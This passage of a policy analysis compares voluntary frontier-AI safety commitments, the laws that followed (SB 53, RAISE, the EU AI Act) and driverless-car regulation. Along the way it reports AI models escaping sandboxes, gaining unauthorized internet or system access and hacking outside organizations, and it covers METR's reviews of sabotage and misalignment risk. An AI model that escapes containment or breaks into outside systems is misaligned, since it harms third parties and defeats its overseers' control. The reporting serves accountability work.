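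That month, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that such commitments no longer made sense for one company while its competitors pressed ahead. Instead of the promise to pause, Anthropic offered more disclosure, including regular risk reports, some with outside review.

Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the AI policy group Encode, included the change in a list of criticisms of Anthropic, along with its deals for $500 billion worth of computing power. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) recounts a long reply by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who defended the revision as necessary for flexibility. Amodei also argued that a company can raise standards across the industry only if its own models are among the best, and he listed costly steps that Anthropic had taken for safety, such as strong safeguards against biological misuse. Mowshowitz, who writes about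 AI, agreed that these steps had cost the company a lot but thought that in several cases other considerations had forced the company to take them.

Kaplan's argument is strongest if one company's pause would let a less careful rival take the lead. The company would then lose a lot by stopping alone, and the world would be little safer. A promise to stop if the other leading developers also stopped would avoid this problem, but it would depend on those developers making the same promise.

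Competition was already fierce in 2023, which weakens the argument. A promise to pause matters only when pausing would hurt the company, and Anthropic withdrew its promise as that point approached. The withdrawal also fits poorly with the Seoul text, in which Anthropic and the other signatories agreed not to develop a model if they couldn't keep its risks below their thresholds. Outsiders who relied on the 2023 policy had no way to object before the change took effect, whereas NHTSA has to invite comments before it changes a binding vehicle standard.

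Anthropic has also made smaller revisions. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists how its thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons have changed since the previous report. A company may need to fix a badly worded threshold. But when the same company writes the threshold, revises it and decides whether a model has reached it, outsiders will struggle to tell whether a revision clarifies the threshold or weakens it.

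### OpenAI's pauses

Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported in August that OpenAI had paused frontier training and moved resources into safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment in which it was supposed to run. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the slowdown to a security incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and to early evidence that OpenAI's forthcoming model Astra might reach the "Critical" threshold for cyberattack abilities in the company's safety framework.

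A second pause ran from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. During the pause, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a trial-and-error method. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and conceded that it would be difficult to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

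OpenAI set out its new arrangements on November 18 in *Managing frontier AI risk*. They cover research, use by staff and public release, and a model must pass a review before it moves from one stage to the next. Frontier training now takes place without live internet access, and the company's strongest models continually test the barriers that contain them. A central system can stop a training job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

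Much of this resembles a vehicle self-assessment, because a company describes its own procedures and nobody outside the company confirms them. But the 35-second figure is better than most figures in the vehicle documents, because it measures performance instead of effort and an inspector with access could check it in a minute.

In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its framework that let it adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, pointed out that the new version also cut back a commitment to test customized versions of its models, and accused OpenAI of "quietly reducing its safety commitments". Like Anthropic's 2026 revision, the 2025 clause makes the company's caution depend partly on what its competitors do.

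The 2026 pauses are evidence that a company will sometimes stop when something goes wrong in its own systems, even at a commercial cost. They are weaker evidence for the framework, because OpenAI itself decided when to stop and when the problem was fixed, and both pauses lasted only weeks.

### What METR could see

Outside review has gone further in AI than it did under the vehicle scheme. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic provided unredacted drafts, answered written questions and let METR interview staff. In the drafts, Anthropic argued that its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models posed very little risk of sabotaging the company's work in ways that could lead to a catastrophe.

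METR (2026) found in May that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about the dangers of AI that automates AI research. In response, Anthropic prepared changes to the report, and METR then published an updated review alongside the original. No one has done anything comparable with a vehicle self-assessment, and even obvious errors were left in the published documents.

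In October METR reviewed the August report's section on misalignment, meaning AI systems that pursue aims their developers did not intend (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication or redacted any part of it but did neither, and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions.

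Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm low as of July 2026. They believed this mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause such harm, and gave less weight to the company's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

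If the risk is low because the models lack the ability to do much damage, this agreement will stop being reassuring as they improve, and the company would need better evidence by then. The missing examples also matter because someone who read only the public report would have come away with too favorable a view.

METR published two more assessments on November 5, based on far wider access. They dealt with AI that speeds up AI research.

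| | October review | November assessments |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Anthropic's internal risk report only | The private report and extensive other non-public data |
| Anthropic's control over the text | Veto and redaction | Redaction, which METR could disclose |
| Redactions | None | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |
| Conclusion | Risk probably low, but the company's evidence could not confidently rule out misalignment | Risk low, but the models had plausibly crossed an early-warning threshold |

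METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic wanted to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. It lists the important evidence that METR could and couldn't discuss. Much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very unsure how to combine it.

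In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low but thought they might already have passed the company's own early-warning threshold. The two judgments are compatible because an early warning is supposed to come before the danger. Someone who read only Anthropic's report would not have learned that an informed outsider disagreed about the threshold.

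Wider access thus made METR's conclusions better informed but harder for anyone else to check. In October, METR had little evidence beyond the company's own account, though readers could follow its reasoning. In November, it had plenty of other evidence, most of which readers had to take on trust. The planned vehicle program AV STEP would have required assessors to list anything a company refused to show them. METR's right to disclose redactions serves a similar purpose, since it prevents a company from concealing that it has withheld information.

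On October 15, three weeks before the November assessments appeared, Anthropic announced a closer arrangement with METR. Six METR staff would have company hardware, office space and nearly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment team, and Anthropic would have no veto over their published risk analysis, according to 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*. Even so, Anthropic chose its reviewer and can end the arrangement, just as a participant could have left AV STEP.

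### Government testing institutes

Britain and the United States each set up an AI safety institute around the time of the first global AI summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The institutes employ specialists who test models, whereas NHTSA has never tested the claims in a vehicle self-assessment. But the institutes have depended on the companies for access to the models.

Four major developers agreed at Bletchley to let governments test their models before release. In April 2024, Politico reported that three of the four had not yet given the British institute such access, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. At the end of 2024, Wang and colleagues credited only OpenAI and Anthropic with sharing non-public information with government, because both had signed agreements that let the US institute test their models directly. Google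 told TIME that it had given the British institute Gemini 2.5 Pro only after the model's public release.

An institute can add evidence of how a model behaves, as a 2026 test showed. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the British institute gave the company's Claude Mythos 5 model a hacking exercise on a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs (21%), the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organizations. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, and Anthropic's safeguards for publicly released models were off.

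The institute published its own account on August 4, 11 weeks before Anthropic's analysis, so readers don't have to rely only on the interpretation of a company with an obvious interest in how people see the event. Mowshowitz recounts that Anthropic had earlier told Congress, in a letter it later walked back, that incidents in which Claude hacked outsiders resulted from a misconfiguration and were not evidence of misaligned goals. The incident also exposed a fault in the institute's own setup, and the institute no longer leaves internet access on by default in these tests.

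Neither institute can order a company to withhold a model. Their influence comes from what they tell the company, their own government and the public.

### After the change of administration

President Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI on his first day in office in January 2025 but, as Wang and colleagues point out, did not cancel the companies' White House commitments. The text is still available in copies such as AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, and under its own terms it should still apply wherever no regulation has replaced it.

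The new administration had little interest in following up on the earlier commitments. In June 2025 it renamed the US institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, dropping "safety" from the name, and focused it more on national security and American competitiveness. The center continued to test models under voluntary agreements.

On September 29, 2026, Trump obtained his own commitments. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that six AI companies signed an accord on what the White House called "super intelligence", with promises on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI were among them. Basu (2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

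An outside audit under the accord could reveal whether a company had kept its other promises. The lack of such a check was the main gap in the 2023 Biden commitments. How much an audit reveals will depend on who chooses the auditor and who sees the findings, questions that carmakers and safety groups also disagreed over in AV STEP. The White House was also considering giving the framework legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

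Two presidents from different parties therefore sought voluntary promises, but they asked for different things. A company that had organized its public reporting around the 2023 list would have had to start again with new headings, much as vehicle developers did when NHTSA replaced its 15-topic letter in 2017.

### The AI record beside the vehicle record

The first four questions about a voluntary scheme have fairly clear answers for both fields.

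| Question | Vehicle self-assessments | AI commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Who takes part? | 27 of 59 developers had published by October 2024 | 16 companies signed the White House text and 20 the Seoul text; 12 of the 20 had published a framework by March 2025 |
| How much do they disclose? | Mainly procedures and measures of effort, with no comparable crash rates | More from the leading companies, including test results and some incidents; on average, public evidence for 53% of the White House indicators |
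| Who checks? | No federal reviewer; some states read the documents before issuing permits | No official monitor of the promises; METR and government institutes examine some companies that agree to it |
| Do the terms last? | NHTSA left them unchanged from 2017, through two changes of president | The 2023 text was never withdrawn, but a new president sought different promises, and companies rewrote their own frameworks |

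The biggest difference is in the third row, and it comes from a small group of companies. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot review of the risks from AI agents inside developers, in which four companies took part: Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. All four had been among the six highest scorers in the White House study. Outside checking has so far gone furthest at companies that were already disclosing the most, and a developer that publishes little can also refuse outside review.

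## Frontier AI laws that followed the voluntary commitments

As of December 2026, large AI developers can still refuse outside review, but some jurisdictions require them to publish safety information. Since January 2026, California has required the biggest frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The European Union's AI Act has imposed duties on developers since August 2025, and EU officials have been able to punish breaches since August 2026. New York's law takes effect on January 1, 2027.

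| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | Duties from August 2, 2025; enforcement from August 2, 2026 |
| Who has the fullest duties | Developers with revenue above $500 million that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Large frontier developers, defined much as in California | Providers of models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ operations |
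| What they must publish | A safety framework, and a report with each new frontier model | A safety framework and other risk documents | A summary of training content |
| Incident deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days for the Code of Practice's main categories |
| Who checks | An emergency office reviews incident reports; the attorney general can sue | Department of Financial Services | The European Commission's AI Office |
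| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million per violation, perhaps more for repeat violations | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

### What California requires

SB 53 sets two tiers of developer, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained, or begun training, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A "large frontier developer" is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. Both must report serious incidents and publish basic facts about each new model, but only large developers must have a framework, and the penalty clause names only them.

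The framework must cover ten subjects, including danger thresholds, safeguards, the security of model weights and risks from the company's internal use of its models. By the day it deploys a new frontier model, a large developer must also publish summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and how far outsiders were involved. Google's three-week delay with Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025 would now be hard to defend, although a company might argue that an "experimental" release doesn't count, because the law exempts access given mainly for developing or evaluating a model.

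Whether a model is "frontier" depends on the computing power used to train it, so a company can't exempt a model just by calling it less advanced. However, outsiders usually don't know how much computing power the company used.

Developers must report only a narrow set of incidents. They must report harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. They must also report stolen weights or a loss of control if someone is hurt or killed. A model that deceives them to get around their controls is reportable only if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

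An AI system could therefore break out of its test environment and hack another company without the developer having to tell California. OpenAI's agent did roughly that to Hugging Face in the summer of 2026. Unless the agent deceived OpenAI in a way that met the last condition, the incident probably fell outside the definition, because nobody is known to have been hurt.

No California official routinely checks whether a framework is adequate or whether the company follows it. The Office of Emergency Services reviews incident reports and receives summaries of risks from internal use, normally every three months. The reports and summaries are exempt from public records requests, but the office will publish anonymized totals each year from 2027. The attorney general can sue a company that breaks its own framework, but would first have to learn of the violation. Employees are the most likely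 source of that information, and the law protects safety staff who report violations.

### One promise and the law it became

The legal duty to publish a safety framework began as a voluntary commitment at the Seoul summit in May 2024. The legal text is similar enough to the commitment to compare them line by line.

| Subject | Seoul commitments | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | Set levels at which severe risks "would be deemed intolerable" | Describe the company's approach to "defining and assessing thresholds" for dangerous capabilities |
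| Following the framework | "Adhere to the commitments" | "Write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" it |
| Risks that can't be kept below the threshold | Promise "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" | No equivalent |
| Outside assessors | Explain "how, if at all," outsiders are involved | Describe the approach to using them, and report their involvement with each new model |
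| Changes to the framework | No specific duty to explain them | Publish a material change and a justification within 30 days |
| Penalty for a breach | None | Up to $1 million per violation |

SB 53's main addition to the voluntary commitments is a requirement that companies comply with their own frameworks. Ignoring a framework, which risked embarrassment in 2025, now risks a lawsuit. But the company still decides where the thresholds lie and which safeguards are adequate. SB 53 also omits the strongest promise in the Seoul text, which was not to build a model whose risks the company can't control. A large developer could therefore honestly publish a framework that allowed it to release almost anything.

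Making a framework binding also gives companies a reason to promise less in it. Anthropic wrote a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet SB 53 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary. SB 53 had been in force for almost two months when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause from the voluntary policy in February 2026, but the law's rules on changing a framework probably didn't apply to that policy. Even if they had, Anthropic could have removed the promise without anyone's approval by publishing the new version and its reasons.

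### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that lawmakers amend it, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). She objected that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). On March 27, 2026, she signed the amended version, which closely follows California's law.

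Under New York's RAISE Act, large developers will have to publish and follow a framework, file disclosures and report safety incidents, according to the law firm Davis Polk. The Machine Herald's *New York Finalizes the RAISE Act* (2026) gives the deadline for reporting incidents as 72 hours. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* puts the maximum penalty at $1 million per violation, but Governor Hochul's December 2025 announcement had mentioned up to $3 million for repeat violations.

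The most important difference between New York's law and California's may be the regulator. New York's Department of Financial Services can write further rules as well as enforce the law, so it could specify what a framework must contain without waiting for the legislature. California's Office of Emergency Services mainly receives documents.

Illinois's law, signed on July 6, 2026, is the first state law to require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The law takes effect in January 2027, but its framework and audit duties start only in January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The firm considers the three state laws a de facto national standard because developers release the same models everywhere.

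*Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, says the auditors will check whether companies comply with their own standards. The audits should settle factual questions that published documents can't, such as whether a company restricts access to its model weights, but they won't tell the public whether the standards are strict enough. Particle News reported that OpenAI and Anthropic publicly supported the bill, and this limit may help explain why. Trade groups criticized the bill, warning about liability, standards and the effects on open-source work.

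### The EU's duties and its Code of Practice

The EU law covers more models. According to the law firm Steptoe, it presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold, and the Commission can designate others. The law has no revenue test. According to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*, providers of all general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content. Models on the market before August 2025 have until 2027 to comply.

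*Article 55* of the Act also requires providers of models with systemic risk to test their models, including by trying to make them misbehave, and to assess and reduce systemic risks. California requires a company to describe how it manages risk and follow that description, whereas the EU's requirement to reduce risk gives officials grounds to object to a framework that is too weak.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice details how companies can comply. Signing is voluntary, and Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI are among the signatories. A company that declines to sign, as Meta did in 2025, is still bound by the underlying duties and must show the Commission that it complies in some other adequate way. Signatories send the AI Office a report on a model's systemic risks before putting the model on the market, according to the law firm BCLP. They have two days to report a serious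 disruption of critical infrastructure and five to report a serious cybersecurity breach. The limit is 15 days for serious harm to health, property or fundamental rights, according to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025).

Signatories to the EU's Code of Practice need to publish only summaries of their frameworks and model reports, and only when this helps to reduce risk, so the public sees less than the regulator does, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. California, by contrast, requires companies to publish their frameworks on their websites and gives officials little else to examine.

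The AI Office can demand documents, test models itself, order a company to reduce risks and have a model withdrawn from the market. Its fines could also be far larger than California's. A fine of 3% of revenue would be $600 million for a company with $20 billion in revenue, while the maximum for one violation of SB 53 is $1 million. But the office prefers to begin with "technical compliance dialogues" (European Commission, *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*), and to use its powers when these aren't enough.

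The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, 2026, three weeks after it gained the power to do so (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). The requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright (Euractiv, *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*).

The Hugging Face hack shows how the EU rules differ from California's in practice. Euractiv reported that OpenAI notified the EU of the hack under the AI Act. In October, Euronews reported that the AI Office had sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about the hack and another incident, in which an Anthropic model gained unauthorized access to three organizations. The office had found that the documents the two companies volunteered were insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic*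 (2026). It wanted to know how many incidents there had been and how the companies had changed their safety practices since, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026).

Constantin (2026) notes in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. One likely difficulty is that the Act applies to models placed on the EU market, and the OpenAI model that escaped was unreleased. SB 53 explicitly covers internal use, though its definition of an incident is narrow.

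EU officials also rely heavily on what companies tell them. In November, three civil society groups and researchers including Stuart Russell wrote to EU leaders that the Act's most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations. They urged the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computing power and test results, and to follow its information requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market.

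### Whether the promises delayed the laws

| Event | Date | Months after the White House commitments |
|---|---|---|
| White House commitments | July 2023 | 0 |
| Seoul commitments | May 2024 | 10 |
| EU duties begin | August 2025 | 24 |
| SB 53 takes effect | January 2026 | 29 |
| EU enforcement begins | August 2026 | 36 |
| RAISE Act takes effect | January 2027 | 41 |
| Illinois framework and audit duties begin | January 2028 | 53 |

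The first lasting legal requirement came two years after the first voluntary commitments. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 had imposed a temporary one, using the Defense Production Act, an emergency production law, to make developers report their largest training runs and safety test results to the government. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

The two-year gap is weak evidence about whether the promises caused a delay. The EU proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before companies made any of the promises, and would presumably have passed it without them. California is a better test, because its legislature passed a stricter bill in 2024 and the governor vetoed it.

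That bill, SB 1047, would have required outside audits, the ability to shut a model down, and reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm. It would have taken effect in January 2025, with audits starting a year later. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024, and signed SB 53 exactly one year later. The veto delayed California's first frontier AI requirements by a year, and SB 53 left out the strictest ones in SB 1047.

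Voluntary commitments probably did not decide the veto. Newsom's stated objection was that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models regardless of how risky their uses were. OpenAI opposed the bill mainly because it wanted federal rules. Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's sponsor, cited the commitments in its defense, replying to OpenAI that the bill only required companies to do what they had already promised.

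In August 2025, OpenAI used voluntary arrangements to argue for lighter state rules. It asked Governor Newsom to treat developers as complying with California's requirements if they had signed the EU Code or a safety agreement with a federal agency. Lawmakers accepted only a small part of this idea. Under SB 53, a company may follow a federal standard for reporting incidents instead of California's if California's Office of Emergency Services has found it at least substantially equivalent. The standard can be a federal guidance document, and a company that chooses to follow it and then ignores it breaks California law.

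There is much stronger evidence that the voluntary commitments supplied SB 53's content. In the bill's findings, the legislature wrote that major developers had already made published frameworks "an industry best practice" but that not all of them reported enough. It concluded that reporting had to be mandatory and standardized. After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom had convened an expert group, and SB 53 was meant to carry out its recommendations. A California State Assembly analysis called SB 53 "very light-touch" and much narrower than SB 1047. According to Shen and Lim's *Landmark laws for AI transparency*, Anthropic supported the bill early but said it would prefer a federal approach.

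The EU Code also drew on existing practice. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared a draft of its safety section with what leading companies had published. For most measures, it found relevant passages from at least five companies. The Georgetown research center CSET nevertheless judged that the final safety chapter "goes far beyond current industry practices". Both can be true, since several companies may have promised each measure without any one company doing them all.

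The voluntary commitments probably made California's SB 53 easier to pass and also helped to limit it. Legislators could require a framework with little resistance because most leading companies already had one. SB 1047, the earlier bill, would have required audits and imposed a duty of care, which went beyond what companies were already doing, and SB 53 included neither.

### False statements about safety

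Companies can also face legal action over statements that no AI law required them to make. Federal and state consumer protection laws generally prohibit claims that are likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their choices. The Federal Trade Commission has applied this rule to privacy policies for decades. In 2012 it settled charges that Facebook had broken its privacy promises to users, and in 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion over alleged violations of that settlement.

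State attorneys general are now applying similar laws to a chatbot. Eight sued OpenAI on October 14, 2026, after Florida sued in June (Tech Policy Press, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). They allege, but have yet to prove, that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it wasn't, and that the chatbot encouraged delusions and gave dangerous medical advice. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with states on policy.

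These suits concern what OpenAI told customers about a product they used. A promise to governments about catastrophic risk would be harder to enforce through such suits, because a state might have to show that the promise reached customers and influenced them. Breaking a promise is also not necessarily deception if the company intended to keep it at the time. A company would face more legal risk if it still advertised a safeguard it had abandoned, and the least if it had only ever called its safeguards "robust".

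SB 53 removes some of these obstacles by banning developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their frontier models or about how they manage that risk. The ban should cover a blog post or a voluntary policy, because it applies whether or not customers are involved and isn't limited to documents the law requires. Reasonable statements made in good faith are exempt.

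When disclosure is voluntary, liability for false statements can lead companies to disclose less. A duty to publish limits this effect because publishing nothing is also a violation, but companies can usually still comply with vague statements.

### The federal position

No federal statute yet requires frontier developers to publish a framework. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. On December 11, Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that get in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", as Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reports. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so SB 53 stays in force unless Congress displaces it or a court strikes it down. Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December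 as well.

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill that would have suspended state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call (2026). Days earlier, Trump had signed an order setting up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models.

After seven weeks of comments, the sponsors introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on July 23. It would require the largest developers to publish safety frameworks, undergo independent audits and report critical incidents to a new Commerce Department official, according to Capitol Releases. States could no longer impose new requirements in those areas but could still enforce general laws, according to the bill tracker PRIA. The consumer protection suits against OpenAI would therefore probably survive, while federal versions would replace much of SB 53 and its counterparts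 in New York and Illinois. Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had opposed the June draft, endorsed the new bill.

Senate negotiators were working on a stronger bill. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that their draft included a duty of care for AI companies and a federal power to block unsafe models, in exchange for overriding state AI laws. The duty of care would restore part of what California lost when SB 1047 was vetoed.

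Eleven AI bills cleared House committees in summer 2026, but none had reached the House floor by September 17 (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the FRONTIER Act as pending in committee. Democrats won both chambers in November, and any bill that hasn't passed when the new Congress convenes in January 2027 will lapse. Sponsors of the FRONTIER Act would then have to reintroduce it, around the same time New York's law takes effect.

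## How far the comparison between cars and frontier AI holds

American frontier AI laws mostly require companies to publish documents and report incidents. Vehicle law goes further by letting a regulator force a company to fix a dangerous car, even one that meets every standard. An AI safety framework that lacks substance may therefore leave the public with very little protection, whereas some remains when a vehicle self-assessment is inadequate. The two fields also differ in how easily outsiders can see failures, how many companies there are, and how fast published documents go out of date.

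### Recalls without a standard

Under the Safety Act, a manufacturer that finds a safety defect has to tell NHTSA and fix it without waiting for an order. For a robotaxi fleet, a recall usually means a public filing and a software update. Waymo filed at least five recalls between December 2025 and November 2026, over its cars' behavior around school buses, flooded roads, freeway construction zones, closed freeway lanes and police directing traffic by hand. No federal motor vehicle safety standard covers how a car should drive in any of these situations.

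In early April 2026, Waymo cars began driving past ramp-closure signs into freeway work zones. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* reports incidents in Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area, and ABC7 San Francisco's *Waymo pulls nearly 3,900 robotaxis after cars drive into closed highway work* (2026) reports at least 13. Waymo restricted freeway driving in May, updated its software, and filed a recall of nearly 3,900 cars in June, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalling 3,900 Robotaxis Over Risk of Entering Closed Construction Zones* (2026).

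The update didn't end the problem. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight more closed-lane incidents between October 1 and November 6, and another three on November 9. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter) reports that two days later the California DMV changed Waymo's permit to bar its driverless cars from freeways. The DMV called the freeway service an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then stopped driving on freeways in its other markets too, and on November 19 it filed a second recall, covering 4,488 cars. The interim remedy was to stay off freeways while Waymo worked on a permanent one.

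Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the autumn incidents. Regulators could still act, because a defect is a risk even if it hasn't hurt anyone. However, they have to wait until the risk appears on a public road, and then find out whether the company's remedy works.

It can take a long time to find out whether a fix has worked. Waymo said in November 2025 that it had finished updating its cars to stop them passing school buses with flashing red lights. A year later, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update was adequate, because most of the known incidents had happened after it, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026).

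### The Cybercab audit

NHTSA can also demand the evidence behind a company's claim that it meets the federal safety standards (FMVSS). On September 3, 2026, Tesla began commercial service in Austin with a small number of Cybercabs, which have no permanently attached brake pedal, steering wheel or mirrors. Zoox had sought an exemption for its vehicles without standard controls, but Tesla certified that the Cybercab complied with every applicable standard. NHTSA opened an audit the day the service began. The audit notice, *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), covers an estimated 1,000 vehicles. The agency will examine the data Tesla relied on and how far the certification depended on Tesla deciding that some standards didn't apply.

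NHTSA had already proposed dropping the requirement for a manual brake pedal in driverless vehicles, which would help Tesla. But the agency said existing standards would stay in force until it finished rewriting them, according to Xinhua's *U.S. regulator opens probe into Tesla Cybercab self-certification* (2026). A binding rule can therefore stay in force while the government is trying to remove it. The White House's 2023 AI commitments had no such protection when a new president lost interest in them.

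The audit is a limited safety check. Opening it doesn't establish that Tesla broke the law, and Tesla didn't have to wait for NHTSA's view before carrying passengers. The audit also concerns pedals and mirrors, so a Cybercab could pass it and still drive badly. NHTSA would have to use its defect power to address bad driving.

### Who could recall an AI model

No US agency has a general power to order a company to fix or withdraw an AI model because it is dangerous.

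| Power | Driverless cars | Frontier AI models in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Demand evidence for a safety claim | NHTSA | The Federal Trade Commission or a state attorney general, when investigating a possible breach of a law they enforce |
| Test the product | NHTSA can test vehicles for compliance | The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, if the company agrees |
| Order a remedy for a dangerous defect | NHTSA | No agency |
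| Restrict where or how the product operates | States with permit systems, such as California | No agency |

The closest American equivalent to a recall of AI software comes from consumer protection law. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission required Everalbum, a photo storage company, to delete face-recognition models it had developed with customers' photos. But the case was about whether Everalbum had deceived customers about their data, and the agency didn't have to decide whether the models were dangerous. State attorneys general can ask a court to order changes to a chatbot, but to get those changes they have to win a lawsuit or reach a settlement.

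California's frontier AI law requires developers to report a loss of control over a model only if someone is hurt or killed. Under a similar rule for cars, Waymo would not have had to report any of its 11 closed-lane incidents in the autumn.

Withdrawing a model would often be technically easy, because a company that runs the model on its own computers can change it or shut it off for everyone, much as Waymo can update its whole fleet. But if the company has published the model's weights, anyone who downloaded them can keep using the old version. A recall power would do little about those copies, so checks before release matter more.

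AI companies might be more candid than vehicle developers because no regulator has the power to order a recall of their products. A vehicle developer that publishes a weakness gives NHTSA evidence for a defect investigation, so it has good reason to be vague. AI developers have less to fear from admitting a problem, which may be part of why Anthropic let METR publish critical reviews of its risk reports. But candor protects people only if someone acts on it, and nobody could order Anthropic to address METR's findings. In this respect, voluntary disclosure is less likely to work for AI than for cars.

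### What outsiders can see

An incident on a public road has a time, a place and often witnesses who don't work for the company, so somebody else may be able to describe it if the company leaves it out of a report. On November 10, for example, a driver filmed a Waymo car trying to pass highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic near San Francisco, according to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026).

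Some vehicle faults are harder to recognize. In IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*, Missy Cummings, an engineer whom NHTSA recruited in late 2021 as its senior safety adviser, discusses "phantom braking", in which a car brakes hard for no obvious reason. A driver who experiences it once can't tell whether the car malfunctioned or reacted to something the driver missed. By May 2022, NHTSA had received 758 complaints about it from owners of two Tesla models, and only the number of complaints made the pattern clear.

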